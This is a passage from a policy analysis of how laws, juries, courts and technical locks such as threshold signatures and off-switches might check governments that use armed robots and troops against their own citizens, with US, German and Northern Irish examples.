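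Requiring approval from either of two leaders is a weaker check than requiring it from one named leader, because the police can ask the second if the first refuses. In the earlier model, an order that 95% of people would refuse goes ahead 5% of the time if one person decides, about 10% of the time if either of two people can approve it, and 0.25% of the time if both must agree.

The department would also have chosen its own authorizers. The mayor appoints San Francisco's police chief, and the chief appoints the senior officers below him, so he could promote people likely to give the answer he wanted. The amendment guarded against a frightened or reckless officer at the scene, which is a real danger, but not against the chief. The police had a case for wanting the option, since a robot can approach a gunman without exposing an officer to his fire. SFPD's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement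 Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) defended the option as a last resort to save lives.

Supervisors Shamann Walton, Dean Preston and Hillary Ronen voted no. Preston said the policy would put Black and brown people in disproportionate danger, Engadget's *San Francisco approves police petition to use robots* reported. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned that courts had often under-enforced the imminent-danger standard and noted that the ordinance needed a second vote. Such votes are usually a technicality, according to Mission Local, but this one came after a week of protests and worldwide news coverage. On December 6 the Board banned police from using robots to kill and sent the question back to a committee.

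EFF and Mission Local report that eight of the eleven supervisors backed the reversal, so at least five changed their position within a week. But an Associated Press story in Fortune (2022) reports that the vote was unanimous and that the Board could still allow deadly robots in limited cases later.

The ban apparently still stands. SFPD's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* limits equipment to the uses it lists, and the Board reviews the policy every year. SFPD wrote in its *Response to AB 481 Letter of Inquiry* (July 2024) that new equipment it planned to buy, apparently robots, "will not be used as a deadly force option". The *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026) still traces the policy to the 2022 ordinance and mentions only one later addition, a separate policy on drones.

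Opponents benefited in 2022 from how easily such rules can be repealed, and the police could benefit later. In San Francisco Bay View's *SFPD’s killer robots are off the table for now*, Matthew Guariglia of EFF said any future compromise would have to be more restrictive because a ban was now the status quo. That gives opponents a bargaining advantage but no legal protection, since an ordinary ordinance could lift the ban. In 2022 they were also helped by a disclosure law and a required wait between two votes. If the police had written the rule as an internal order, the Board would not have voted on it.

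### What the Posse Comitatus Act forbids

A *posse comitatus* is the group of people a sheriff could summon to help enforce the law. The Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to willfully use the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force to execute the laws, unless the Constitution or Congress expressly authorizes it. Judge Charles Breyer's *Opinion Granting Injunctive Relief* (2025), his ruling on the Los Angeles deployment, explains that courts mostly ask whether soldiers took a direct part in law enforcement or only gave passive help. For example, the Navy could hold and transport a suspect for the FBI, but a Navy investigator broke the law by searching for people sharing child pornography and supplying the basis for a search warrant.

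Representative William Kimmel of Maryland, who introduced the bill, worried about officers who would rather not use force. He warned that a president could "subject every reluctant commander to the order of any political miscreant" until he controlled the whole army. But limiting a government's use of force can also leave people without its protection. After the Civil War, federal troops had protected the right of newly freed Black men to vote, and many of the Act's supporters were Southern Democrats who wanted the troops gone. Breyer acknowledges that the fight over the bill was largely about Black Southerners' access to the ballot.

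The Insurrection Act is the main exception. It allows a president to use troops at home in three situations:

- A state's governor or legislature asks for them.
- Obstruction or rebellion makes it "impracticable" to enforce federal law through the courts.
- Violence or conspiracy deprives people of constitutional rights, and the state cannot or will not protect them.

President Eisenhower invoked the Insurrection Act in 1957 to enforce court orders desegregating schools in Little Rock, Arkansas. The Act's earliest predecessor, passed in 1792, required a judge to find that the ordinary courts could not enforce the law before the president could call out the militia. Congress later removed that requirement with an ordinary statute. A president who acts without a state's request now makes the finding himself, without needing a judge to agree.

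### Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago

In June 2025, people in Los Angeles protested against immigration raids. Some threw concrete, rocks and a Molotov cocktail, though Judge Breyer found that local police kept control. President Trump took 4,000 members of California's National Guard, which the governor normally commands, into federal service, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent about 700 Marines. To call up the Guard, Trump used the lesser-known Section 12406 rather than the Insurrection Act. Section 12406 allows a president to call up the Guard during a rebellion, or when he is "unable with the regular forces" to execute the laws.

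At an Army briefing on June 7, everyone agreed that Guard troops under federal command could not do police work. The soldiers' training slides listed twelve forbidden functions. Pentagon leaders then issued an instruction, at first only orally, that allowed four of the twelve: security patrols, traffic control, crowd control and riot control. The Pentagon claimed a "constitutional exception" for protecting federal property, staff and functions. An Army representative emailed federal agencies, advising them to use "protection" instead of "security" when they requested troops.

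Through mid-July, soldiers accompanied immigration officers on about three quarters of their operations in the Los Angeles area. More than 300 also went with about 200 federal agents to a marijuana farm over 140 miles from downtown. The soldiers had instructions to report violations of their rules on the use of force, including violations of the Act, but none is known to have reported one. Since about 4,700 people took part, this is evidence that the old check was weak, but it is limited evidence because nobody ordered them to shoot and their trainers had told them that the work was lawful.

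Their commander, Major General Scott Sherman, did object to a Department of Homeland Security plan to put military vehicles on the road through MacArthur Park on Father's Day, when he expected large crowds. Bovino, a department official, questioned Sherman's loyalty to the country. The operation took place on July 7, with Hegseth's approval and about 80 soldiers stationed outside the park. Sherman's objection seems to have helped change the date and the plan, but it did not stop the operation.

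On September 2 Breyer ruled that the deployment had violated the Act. He accepted that soldiers guarding federal buildings are unlikely to be enforcing the law, but wrote that the Act recognizes only express exceptions and the president cannot create others. The government argued in its appeal, *Brief for appellants* (2025), that California had no right to sue under the Act, that Section 12406 authorized the Guard to execute the laws, and that the troops had not been doing police work.

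The main appeals rulings since then have addressed a different question, whether Trump could call up the Guard at all. In June 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had deferred heavily to the president's judgment and let the Los Angeles deployment continue. Another panel of the court relied on that decision in a case about Portland, Oregon. The Portland ruling rested partly on data that the Justice Department later admitted were false, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026).

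A judge blocked the deployment in Chicago, and on December 23 the Supreme Court left that block in place by 6–3 (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago*, 2025). The Posse Comitatus Act was central to the majority's reasoning, which is quoted in HSToday's *Supreme Court Blocks National Guard Deployment to Chicago*. The majority concluded that "regular forces" probably means the regular military, so the president can call up the Guard under that clause only if the military is unable to execute the laws. That condition probably applies only where the military could legally execute them, and the Act makes such situations rare. The order was preliminary, and Justices Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch dissented.

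The government then dropped its requests to keep the Los Angeles and Portland deployments going while it appealed, but each time it reserved its other arguments. Control of California's troops returned to Governor Gavin Newsom on December 31, according to Bloomberg Law's *National Guard Troops in LA to Return to Newsom’s Control* (2025). Oregon's troops began going home in January, and in February the court granted the government's request to dismiss its Portland appeals.

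The government asked to drop its Los Angeles appeal too, but a Ninth Circuit panel refused. RedState's *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026) reports that the judges did not want a party to escape an unfavorable precedent and remain free to raise the same arguments again. On October 23, 2026, they ruled 2–1 that Trump had exceeded his authority and that there had been no rebellion. Judge Mark Bennett dissented because he thought the panel should have let the government drop the appeal, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules*.

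That ruling came more than sixteen months after the president's order, and almost ten months after California regained control of its troops. It will constrain later call-ups in the western states, but a ruling that late would not stop a ruler who needed troops for only one night. Just Security notes that a president could still invoke the Insurrection Act, or send active-duty troops under a claim of inherent constitutional power, although the Supreme Court's reasoning makes both harder.

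### Six ways to end a rule without repealing it

The Pentagon in Los Angeles and the police in San Francisco both got around a rule without a repeal. Governments have at least six ways to do this, and each would also work against a human-in-the-loop mandate.

- Legislators can add an exception. The Posse Comitatus Act has several narrow ones, for quarantines and national parks among others, besides the Insurrection Act. A mandate might start with an exception for mass shooters and later gain one for riots.
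- A leader can declare an emergency that triggers an exception already in the law. This works best when he also decides whether the emergency exists, as under most of the Insurrection Act. A trial judge quickly found that Trump had not met the legal conditions for his call-up in Los Angeles, but the appeals court let it continue, and troops stayed until December.
- Lawyers can reinterpret the rule, as the Pentagon's did when it declared four of the twelve forbidden functions lawful. Under a mandate, they could decide that approving a mission counts as approving every shot.
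- An official can waive the rule if the text allows it. The Homeland Security Department's AI policy has such a clause, and so does the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for its reviews. The Posse Comitatus Act does not.
- Nobody may enforce it. Violating the Act is a federal crime, but the prosecutors work for the same president who commands the troops, and they have almost never used it. In San Francisco, the police missed the deadline for the first annual report on their equipment, Preston (2024), in *SFPD Compliance With Assembly Bill 481*, complained.
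- A government can give the work to an agency outside the rule. The Act names five military services, so it does not cover immigration agents, or Guard troops under a governor's command. Guard troops also stayed in Washington, D.C., under a different legal provision, after the courts had ruled against the other deployments, according to UA.News' *US court rules Trump’s California National Guard deployment unlawful*. San Francisco's ban binds only its police department.

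The Act has probably lasted so long partly because presidents have a lawful way around it, so its survival is weaker evidence of its strength than it seems. But the Act is also short, has no waiver, and is taught by the Army to its own people. William Harrington, the Army official who raised it at the June 7 briefing, testified that "everyone knew that the Posse Comitatus Act applied". Officers who know a rule can object when someone reinterprets it, and can later tell a court what happened.

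The Posse Comitatus Act applies no matter how many soldiers a task requires. An armed robot that belongs to the Army is presumably part of the Army, so using it to police a city would break the law just as using a battalion would. A mandate that only requires an operator's approval would not prohibit that use.

### Can a government repeal refusal?

Mass refusal is not a legal rule, so legislators cannot repeal it and lawyers cannot waive it. The soldiers in Los Angeles did learn the Pentagon's mistaken reinterpretation of the law, but soldiers can also refuse for reasons that have little to do with law, such as recognizing people in the crowd.

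A sceptic can object that governments can also remove the check that refusal provides, by replacing soldiers and police with machines. The budget that pays for this need not mention refusal, and most of the people who vote for it will be thinking about costs and casualties. On this view, refusal is even less secure than a mandate, because repealing a mandate at least starts an argument about the use of force at home.

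Political decisions can indeed end the check, but they take much longer to carry out. Suppose a country has 100,000 enforcers and replaces 10,000 of them with machines each year. After a four-year presidential term, 60,000 human enforcers are left. The US Constitution also limits each Army appropriation to two years, so every new Congress has to vote on the money again. This gives opponents, and officers who see that they will lose their jobs, several chances to stop the program.

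A lost mandate, on the other hand, is easier to restore. San Francisco reversed its vote within a week because it only had to change a written policy. A government that regretted replacing its enforcers would need years to recruit and train new ones, and a leader who controlled the machines could stop it from trying.

While soldiers and police still do most of the work, requiring a human operator for the few machines adds to the check that soldiers and police provide by being able to refuse. Once machines do the work, the requirement has to replace that check, and officials can use any of the six methods against it at short notice. Legislators who agree to the machines because the law requires an operator are giving up a check that takes years to remove for one that a president's lawyers might weaken with a memorandum. Putting the requirement in the constitution, as was done with the criminal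 jury, would make it harder to repeal or add exceptions to, but officials could still reinterpret it or decline to enforce it.

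## The criminal jury: a broad veto that law has protected

In the United States, someone who denies a serious crime can insist that the government persuade a group of ordinary people, usually twelve, before punishing him. The criminal jury is thus an example of a law requiring many people to consent before a state uses its power against a person. The comparison with armed machines is this reference's own, since the judges and officials cited in support were writing about trials.

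### How a jury resists selection and pressure

Court officials draw potential jurors at random from lists of residents, such as voters and licensed drivers. Jurors usually serve for only one trial, so a prosecutor cannot test them on small cases and keep the obedient ones, as a ruler could with operators.

Lawyers and judges can still dismiss some prospective jurors before the trial, so some selection remains. In death-penalty cases, judges remove people who would never vote for execution. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1986, even though it assumed that the remaining jurors were somewhat more likely to convict. The Air Force screens missile crews in much the same way, but in a courtroom the defense can dismiss jurors too.

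Jurors deliberate in private and give no reasons for their verdict. Britain bans people from asking jurors about their deliberations. Operators lack this secrecy when a console logs each decision, because their superiors can see who refused.

A conviction also requires a unanimous jury, which is a very old rule. In the fourteenth century, an English juror held out against the other eleven for two days and told the judges he would rather die in prison than give in. They jailed him and accepted the verdict of the eleven, but the courts later threw out that verdict and released him. One juror's veto is only temporary, since the prosecutor may retry the case before a new jury, but a unanimous acquittal is final because the Constitution forbids trying someone twice for the same offense.

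### Edward Bushell's two months in jail

The jury's veto would help little if judges could punish jurors for acquitting, as English courts once did. According to the encyclopedia article *Bushell's Case*, the Star Chamber, a royal court that Parliament abolished in 1641, often treated an acquittal against the evidence as corrupt.

In 1670 a London court tried two Quakers, William Penn and William Mead, over a gathering of about 300 people in Gracechurch Street. The jurors held out for two days and acquitted both men. The court fined each juror 40 marks, about £27, and jailed them until they paid, according to 6KBW, a group of London barristers. Four refused to pay, according to *Jurors v. Judges in Later Stuart England* (1986). After about two months in Newgate prison, one of the four, Edward Bushell, asked another court for a writ of habeas corpus, which makes a jailer justify holding a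 prisoner.

In the *Case of the Imprisonment of Edward Bushell*, reported in Howell's State Trials, Chief Justice John Vaughan ruled that a judge cannot fine or jail jurors for their verdict. If jurors had to follow the judge or be punished, he wrote, the jury would be "but a troublesome delay, great charge, and of no use". The same objection applies to a human operator whose superiors can punish him for refusing.

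Vaughan's other main argument applies poorly to operators. He reasoned that jurors came from the neighborhood and might know things the judge did not, such as a witness's bad reputation, so the judge could not tell whether their verdict went against the evidence they had. An operator's superiors, however, can usually see exactly what was on his screen. A law protecting his refusal would therefore have to rest on his right to judge the order for himself.

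### What the US Supreme Court has said the jury is for

In 1966 Gary Duncan, a Black 19-year-old in Louisiana, stopped his car to get two younger cousins away from four white boys. The cousins had recently moved to a formerly all-white school. The white witnesses testified that Duncan slapped one of the boys on the elbow, while he and his cousins said he only touched it. A judge denied him a jury trial, convicted him and sentenced him to 60 days in jail for an offense that carried up to two years.

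In *Duncan v. Louisiana* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court held that states must offer a jury in serious criminal cases. The Court wrote that the right exists "to prevent oppression by the Government", including by judges "too responsive to the voice of higher authority". It quoted the English judge Patrick Devlin, who thought a tyrant would first subdue Parliament and then abolish or weaken trial by jury.

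The justices also admitted that a fair system without juries is easy to imagine. The Netherlands, for example, leaves verdicts to professional judges. *Duncan* allows trials without a jury for petty offenses, generally those that carry no more than six months in jail.

The Court relied on *The American Jury* (1966), in which Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided 3,576 cases that juries had heard. In about 17% of them, the jury acquitted a defendant the judge would have convicted, and in about 2% the reverse was true. This is some evidence that twelve ordinary people refuse to convict more often than one official, though defendants who expect sympathy from a jury are also more likely to choose one. Kalven and Zeisel also found that the side with a majority on the first ballot nearly always won, so a lone juror seldom uses his veto.

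Two states had weakened that veto. Louisiana began to allow convictions by ten votes to two after a constitutional convention in 1898. One of the convention's committee chairmen said its purpose was white supremacy. The delegates knew that courts would strike down an open ban on Black jurors. Under the new rule, prosecutors could ignore one or two Black jurors on a mostly white jury. Oregon adopted a similar rule in the 1930s. If jurors voted independently, as in the earlier model, and each had a 20% chance of refusing to convict, allowing conviction by ten votes would raise the chance of a conviction from 7% to 56%.

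The Supreme Court upheld both states' rules in 1972, but in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020) it reversed itself and required unanimity in every state. Louisiana had sentenced Evangelisto Ramos to life without parole after a jury convicted him by a 10–2 vote. Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that the right to a jury would be hollow if a "jury" could mean "a single person rubberstamping convictions". He also refused to weigh the costs and benefits of unanimity, because the people had already chosen it when they adopted the Sixth Amendment.

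That is much firmer protection than an ordinary law or a Pentagon directive has. But Louisiana convicted people without unanimous juries for 120 years while the Sixth Amendment was in force, and in 2021 the Court declined to apply *Ramos* to most prisoners whose appeals had already ended.

### When jurors acquit people they believe are guilty

Jurors can acquit someone who plainly broke the law, because nobody can punish them for it or overturn the acquittal. Lawyers call this jury nullification. Since 1895 the Supreme Court has said that federal jurors have a duty to follow the judge's instructions on the law, and judges do not have to tell them they can do otherwise.

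Opponents of slavery used this power against the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which made it a crime to help people escape from slavery. In February 1851 a crowd of mostly Black Bostonians rushed into a federal courtroom and freed Shadrach Minkins, who had escaped from Virginia. Minkins reached Canada. The government tried several of the rescuers and convicted none. Years later, a juror who had blocked a conviction reportedly told Richard Henry Dana, a defense lawyer, that he had driven Minkins part of the way to Canada.

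Juries did not always refuse to convict, and the protection they offer depends heavily on who selects the jurors. In 1859 a federal jury in Cleveland convicted two of the men who had rescued John Price, another fugitive, near Oberlin, Ohio. The jurors were reportedly all Democrats, members of the party more willing to enforce the Act.

White jurors in the South used the same power to protect lynchers. In September 1955 an all-white Mississippi jury took about an hour to acquit Roy Bryant and J. W. Milam of murdering Emmett Till, a Black 14-year-old from Chicago. A few months later the two men described the killing to *Look* magazine for money, but Mississippi could not try them for the murder again.

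So a broad veto gives power to the majority in the area, or to the majority of those eligible to serve. The Mississippi jurors were refusing to let the state protect Black residents, and a veto over the use of force could have the same effect. A panel of twelve white residents of Little Rock would very probably have refused to let President Eisenhower's troops desegregate the schools. Drawing jurors from the whole population helps, but a minority that makes up a tenth of the population will often have nobody on a panel of twelve.

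### A right that defendants give up

American jurors now decide very few criminal cases. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, 97.7% of federal convictions came from guilty pleas, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime*. Of 66,662 cases, 1,563 went to trial, some before a judge without a jury. Three quarters of murder defendants pleaded guilty, as did all but 75 of 25,119 people in immigration cases. The figures leave out people whom juries acquitted, who have numbered only a few hundred a year recently.

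Jed Rakoff, a federal judge, has written of the "virtual extinction" of jury trials. Defendants who go to trial and lose usually get longer sentences than those who plead guilty, and many critics blame this "trial penalty" for the decline. Hafetz and Allenbaugh (2025), in *Sentencing Stats Show That the Trial Penalty Is Substantially Overstated*, dispute the size of the penalty in most white-collar cases. Even if they are right, 96.3% of defendants in fraud, theft and embezzlement cases pleaded guilty.

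Plea bargaining can bypass the jury without any legislature repealing the right to one. The right belongs to the defendant, so a prosecutor can offer him a shorter sentence for giving it up. A defender of the system can reply that most defendants who accept are guilty, and that prosecutors bargain more fairly when they might have to face a jury. In *Duncan*, the U.S. Supreme Court made a similar argument about defendants who choose to have a judge decide their case. The threat of a jury probably restrains some prosecutors, just as the threat of mutiny restrains some rulers, but both effects are hard to measure.

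People facing an armed machine would have nothing to trade, so a panel that had to approve force could not fall out of use in quite this way. But jury trials also became rarer because they are slow and expensive, and a police force that needed a panel's approval thousands of times a year would have the same reason to look for a faster, cheaper procedure.

### Northern Ireland's courts without juries

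During the conflict in Northern Ireland, the British government was holding suspected terrorists without trial. In the autumn of 1972 it asked a commission under Lord Diplock, a senior judge, how to bring more of them before the courts. Within about two months, Diplock reported that terrorists were intimidating jurors and recommended that a judge sitting without a jury try a list of terrorist offenses. The government presented this to Parliament as a change for "the present emergency", according to Hansard (1972), the official record of debates.

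The "Diplock courts" lasted until 2007. By default, anyone charged with a listed offense was tried without a jury. The Northern Ireland Office's *Non-Jury Trials* (2024) reports that the courts still heard an average of 64 cases a year in their last five years, well after the 1998 peace agreement.

A 2007 law made jury trials the norm again in Northern Ireland but let the chief prosecutor order a trial without a jury. To do so, the prosecutor must suspect that the case meets one of four conditions, such as a link between the defendant and a banned organization, and believe that a jury trial might impair justice. Lord Carlile, whose report led to the change, told the House of Lords that critics called the new version the "I can't believe it's not Diplock" courts, according to Parallel Parliament's *Justice and Security (Northern Ireland) Act 2007* (2025).

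The 2007 powers expire every two years unless Parliament extends them. This forces a debate, but Parliament has extended them every time. Irish Legal News' *Non-jury courts set to continue in Northern Ireland* reported that ministers hoped the 2021 extension would "be the last". Parliament approved another in 2023 and a ninth in July 2025, which runs until July 31, 2027.

Who makes the decision seems to matter more. Another law, which also covers England and Wales, lets a judge order a trial without a jury if prosecutors prove a real danger of jury tampering. The Northern Ireland Office counted no such trials in three years, compared with 28 under the prosecutor's power. The comparison is imperfect because prosecutors in Northern Ireland have little reason to use the harder route while the easier one exists.

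The government's case has some merit. Paramilitary groups still drive people from their homes, and fear can compromise a juror's independence as much as a bribe can. In a trial without a jury, the judge must give reasons for a conviction, and the defendant can appeal without permission. Such trials were also only 0.8% of those in Northern Ireland's main criminal court in 2023. The Northern Ireland Office's *Non-Jury Trials* (2025) summarizes a public consultation in which nine of 17 respondents accepted another extension and three objected. Some respondents pointed out that evidence of jury intimidation is scarce partly because these cases have gone without juries for so long. An emergency exception can become hard to end when nobody can see whether the ordinary rule would work.

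### What would carry over to armed machines

A law about armed machines could borrow most of the jury's features. It could require officials outside the ruler's control to choose people at random, use each person only once and keep their votes secret, and it could make it a crime to punish anyone for refusing. Several people would have to agree and, unlike a lone operator, they could hear one another's doubts.

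The biggest difference is that jurors hear evidence for days, months after the event, while police facing a gunman have minutes or seconds to decide. Jurors also hear a defense lawyer, but nobody would speak for the crowd before a panel that had to decide at once. And an appeals court can free someone whom jurors wrongly convicted, which isn't possible for someone who has been shot dead.

Juries also decide only whether the state may punish someone, usually after police have used whatever force it took to arrest him, so they have never been in a position to stop soldiers from attacking a crowd. A government willing to detain people without trial, as Britain did in Northern Ireland, does not need a jury's consent.

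Speed matters less when a government plans its use of force in advance, as China's leaders did in 1989 and President Yoon did in 2024. Both governments had time to summon twelve people and hear an argument against the order. But police who plan to rescue hostages have good reason not to tell twelve strangers beforehand, and a leader who plans a coup would say his operation needed the same secrecy.

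## Designs that would require many consents or let machines refuse

Several writers have proposed checks that would act sooner than a jury does. Some proposals would require many people to consent before machines use force, and others call for machines that refuse unlawful orders. The history of older rules suggests four questions about each proposal: whether the ruler can choose the people who must consent, whether officials can drop the rule without a public argument, whether it still works in an emergency, and who enforces it against the government that owns the machines.

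### Votes and keys

Forethought suggests two ways to keep any one person from commanding enough autonomous weapons for a coup. The one most like today's armies would give each junior officer a small group of machines, so that a general could command a large force only through human subordinates. If each officer had ten machines, an order to 1,000 machines would pass through 100 officers. This would work at the speed of a normal army because nobody has to convene a meeting. Its weakness is that the general may also decide which officers are promoted and given machines.

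The other is to require approval from several people, as described earlier. Here they would be high-ranking officials, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. But heads of state usually appoint such officials and can often replace those who refuse.

Either rule depends on people obeying it, but cryptography can make a machine ignore an order that lacks the required consents. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret number among several holders so that, for example, any three can recover it but any two learn nothing. The designer picks a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and gives each holder a different point on the curve. Three holders can combine their points to find the parabola and the secret, but two cannot, because parabolas through two points can cross the axis anywhere. A weapon would need a related technique called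 threshold signatures, in which the holders jointly sign an order without ever assembling the key. If they had to assemble it, whoever did so for the first order could approve every later order alone.

ICANN, the organization that runs the internet's naming system, protects its master key in a similar way. At least three of seven volunteers from around the world normally have to attend a ceremony before its staff can use the key. When the pandemic stopped travel in April 2020, volunteers sent their keys to ICANN's staff and watched by video, and the staff signed nine months' worth of material at once instead of the usual three. This response was sensible and harmed nobody, but it gave the volunteers' keys to the staff they were supposed to check.

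Armed forces may also dislike the locks on their own weapons. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, wrote that until 1977 the Air Force kept the codes that unlocked Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros so that the codes could not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. A government that owns armed robots employs engineers who can replace the part that checks the signatures. Replacing it in hundreds of robots takes time, though, and the engineers would know they were disabling the check, so they too could refuse.

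### Limits on the machines

A cap on the number of machines each operator may run keeps the number of operators needed high. In the earlier model, 2,000 loyalists who each authorized 100 machines ran 200,000. With a cap of two machines each, they could run only 4,000. The ruler may still choose every operator, but he has to choose many more, which makes selection slower and easier to notice. The cap adds no delay in an emergency.

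But a cap on machines per operator also cancels much of the saving that made the machines attractive, so governments will want to relax it. US aviation rules adopted in 2016 let a pilot fly only one small drone at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration waived the limit. The agency has often waived it, for example for light shows in which one pilot runs hundreds of drones. Few people object to the shows, but they illustrate how regulators relax such a limit once software can handle more machines. The law would also have to forbid a police force from seating twenty operators at consoles and having one supervisor decide for all of them.

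A limit on how many armed machines a government may use at home would resemble existing limits on troop numbers. Congress sets the size of each US armed service every year, and a 1990 treaty limits Germany's armed forces to 370,000 people. A state that owned only a few hundred armed robots would still need thousands of soldiers and police for a national crackdown.

More tentatively, Forethought suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Inside the country they could act only against foreign invaders or AI systems, and only human soldiers would deal with an uprising by humans. The rule doesn't depend on anyone's consent, so a ruler couldn't get around it by choosing who consents. But it is hard to decide which machines the rule should cover. Forethought warns that a machine's capabilities matter more than its intended function, because a government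 could quickly convert general-purpose robots into weapons. The robot that Dallas police used against a gunman, for example, was built for bomb disposal.

### Courts, parliaments and local governments

The United States already requires a special court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, to approve requests to spy on suspected foreign agents inside the country. From 1979 through 2012 it received about 34,000 applications and rejected 11. The number of rejections understates the court's influence, because government lawyers withdrew or rewrote applications that it was likely to reject. Its presiding judge reported that over three months in 2013, about a quarter of applications changed substantially after the court's review.

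The chief justice chooses the judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, so a president cannot pack it directly. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve surveillance himself and apply to the court within seven days. Approval after the fact works for a wiretap, which a judge can order stopped, but a judge cannot undo a shooting. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush secretly ordered some surveillance without applying to the court, so its judges had no chance to reject it. The public learned of the surveillance only four years later. With armed machines, the weapon would have to stay locked until its use was approved, or enough people would have to notice that the approval was missing.

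Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, gives parliament a power better suited to emergencies. The government may use soldiers against organized, armed insurgents if the police cannot cope, but it must stop if either chamber of parliament demands it. The government can act at once, but it cannot quickly replace the members of parliament who can stop it. South Korea's parliament had a similar power over martial law, which is why President Yoon tried to keep its members from meeting.

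With armed machines, parliament could enforce such a vote itself if it controlled a remote off-switch. Forethought recommends hard-coded off-switches, which do not depend on a neural network behaving as its trainers intended. Their purpose is to stop machines that attempt a coup, but they would also work against a president who used the machines to attempt one. An enemy who stole the switch could disable the country's weapons, so armed forces would resist giving it to anyone outside their control.

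Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, argue that tribal governments, tenant councils and other local institutions should be able to authorize or reject government algorithms within their own domains. They write about algorithms used to allocate welfare or assess criminal risk, not about armed force. They draw on Protestant political thought of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and also defend an individual's constitutional right to resist systems that intrude on conscience.

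If cities had this veto over armed robots, a president could not choose the people who must consent, because local voters elect them. A city with a veto over all federal force could use it to block protection for a minority, as the panel of white Little Rock residents would have done. A veto over machines alone would not give a city that power, because a president could still send soldiers.

### A protected right to refuse

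Any design that relies on human operators has to protect those who refuse. German soldiers may refuse an order that violates human dignity, and they must refuse one that would make them commit a crime. In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff refused to keep working on a military software project because his superiors could not rule out that it would support the war in Iraq. A military court ordered his demotion, but in 2005 the Federal Administrative Court overturned the sentence, ruling that his freedom of conscience protected him.

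Like the American ruling for Captain Tilley, this one protected an officer's career but let the army give his work to someone else. A refusal would check the ruler only if it bound him too, for instance by taking the operator's machines out of service for the rest of the operation. In a war, commanders could reasonably object that this might let one officer with a grudge disarm his unit. At a protest, it would leave a few robots idle.

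### Making the rule hard to repeal

Unless these rules were entrenched, a government could repeal any of them shortly before it wanted to break them. Amending the US Constitution requires two thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 of the 50 states. Those requirements would protect a rule about armed machines once it was in the Constitution, but they also make adding one very hard.

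Some constitutions forbid certain amendments. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law protects human dignity, democracy, the rule of law and the federal system from amendment. Its drafters remembered March 1933, when the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without parliament. The vote was 444 to 94, more than the two thirds required, but the police had arrested many Communist members or driven them into hiding, and Nazi storm troopers stood in the hall.

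In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners, partly because killing innocent passengers violated their dignity. Article 79(3) protects dignity, so parliament could not restore the law by amending the constitution. The court also held that soldiers could not use military weapons in such emergencies at home. That limit came from a part of the constitution that parliament can amend, and in 2012 the court itself relaxed it for catastrophes, though it said that danger from a demonstrating crowd did not count as one.

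An unamendable clause also depends on the judges who apply it. The Honduran constitution of 1982 limited presidents to a single term and forbade amending that limit. In December 2012 the Honduran Congress, led by Juan Orlando Hernández, dismissed four of the five judges in the supreme court's constitutional chamber. In 2015 the new chamber ruled that the ban on re-election did not apply, so Hernández, by then president, could run again without amending the clause. He won a second term in 2017.

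Treaties give other governments a reason to object when a state breaks a rule, but states can usually leave them. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, because they feared Russia. Withdrawal takes six months and is public, so a government could not drop the rule quietly.

### Human rights law and the talks in Geneva

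Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argue that human rights law may already require human control of autonomous weapons. They accept for the sake of argument that machines could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. But those laws permit soldiers to kill enemy fighters without obliging them to, so a soldier can always let a lawful target go. A machine that attacks every lawful target removes that possibility.

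Shany and Shereshevsky use an example that the philosopher Michael Walzer took from George Orwell. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, Orwell held his fire when an enemy soldier ran past holding up his trousers. For Shany and Shereshevsky, Orwell's freedom to choose matters more than his sympathy. That freedom preserves the humanity of the soldier who chooses, and it lets the person in danger hope that his fate is still open. They treat both as part of human dignity.

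They argue that human rights law addresses this kind of dignity, though the laws of war do not. The UN Human Rights Committee, on which Shany was then serving, interpreted the right to life as including a life with dignity. It also said that states should not use autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgment, "either in times of war or in times of peace", unless they had established that such use was compatible with that right.

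Shany and Shereshevsky write about war, but their legal argument fits policing better. The laws of war do not apply outside armed conflict, so nobody has to decide whether they override human rights law. Their moral argument fits policing less well. Police may normally shoot only to prevent death or serious injury, so officers have no general permission to kill that they could decline to use out of mercy.

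Shany and Shereshevsky concede that it is "in doubt" whether such a duty exists, and that a state could argue that machines' better performance outweighs it. They also count a human on the loop as sufficient control, so a single operator would satisfy the duty, even one the ruler chose for his lack of mercy.

States have also spent more than a decade discussing new rules under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other weapons (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). In November 2026 the parties held a five-day review conference in Geneva, where a clear majority at first supported negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028.

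*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by a supporter of a treaty, describes how the two countries weakened the text. On the last night, the proposed "protocol" became an "instrument". At about 2 a.m., the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and by 3:30 they had been removed. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

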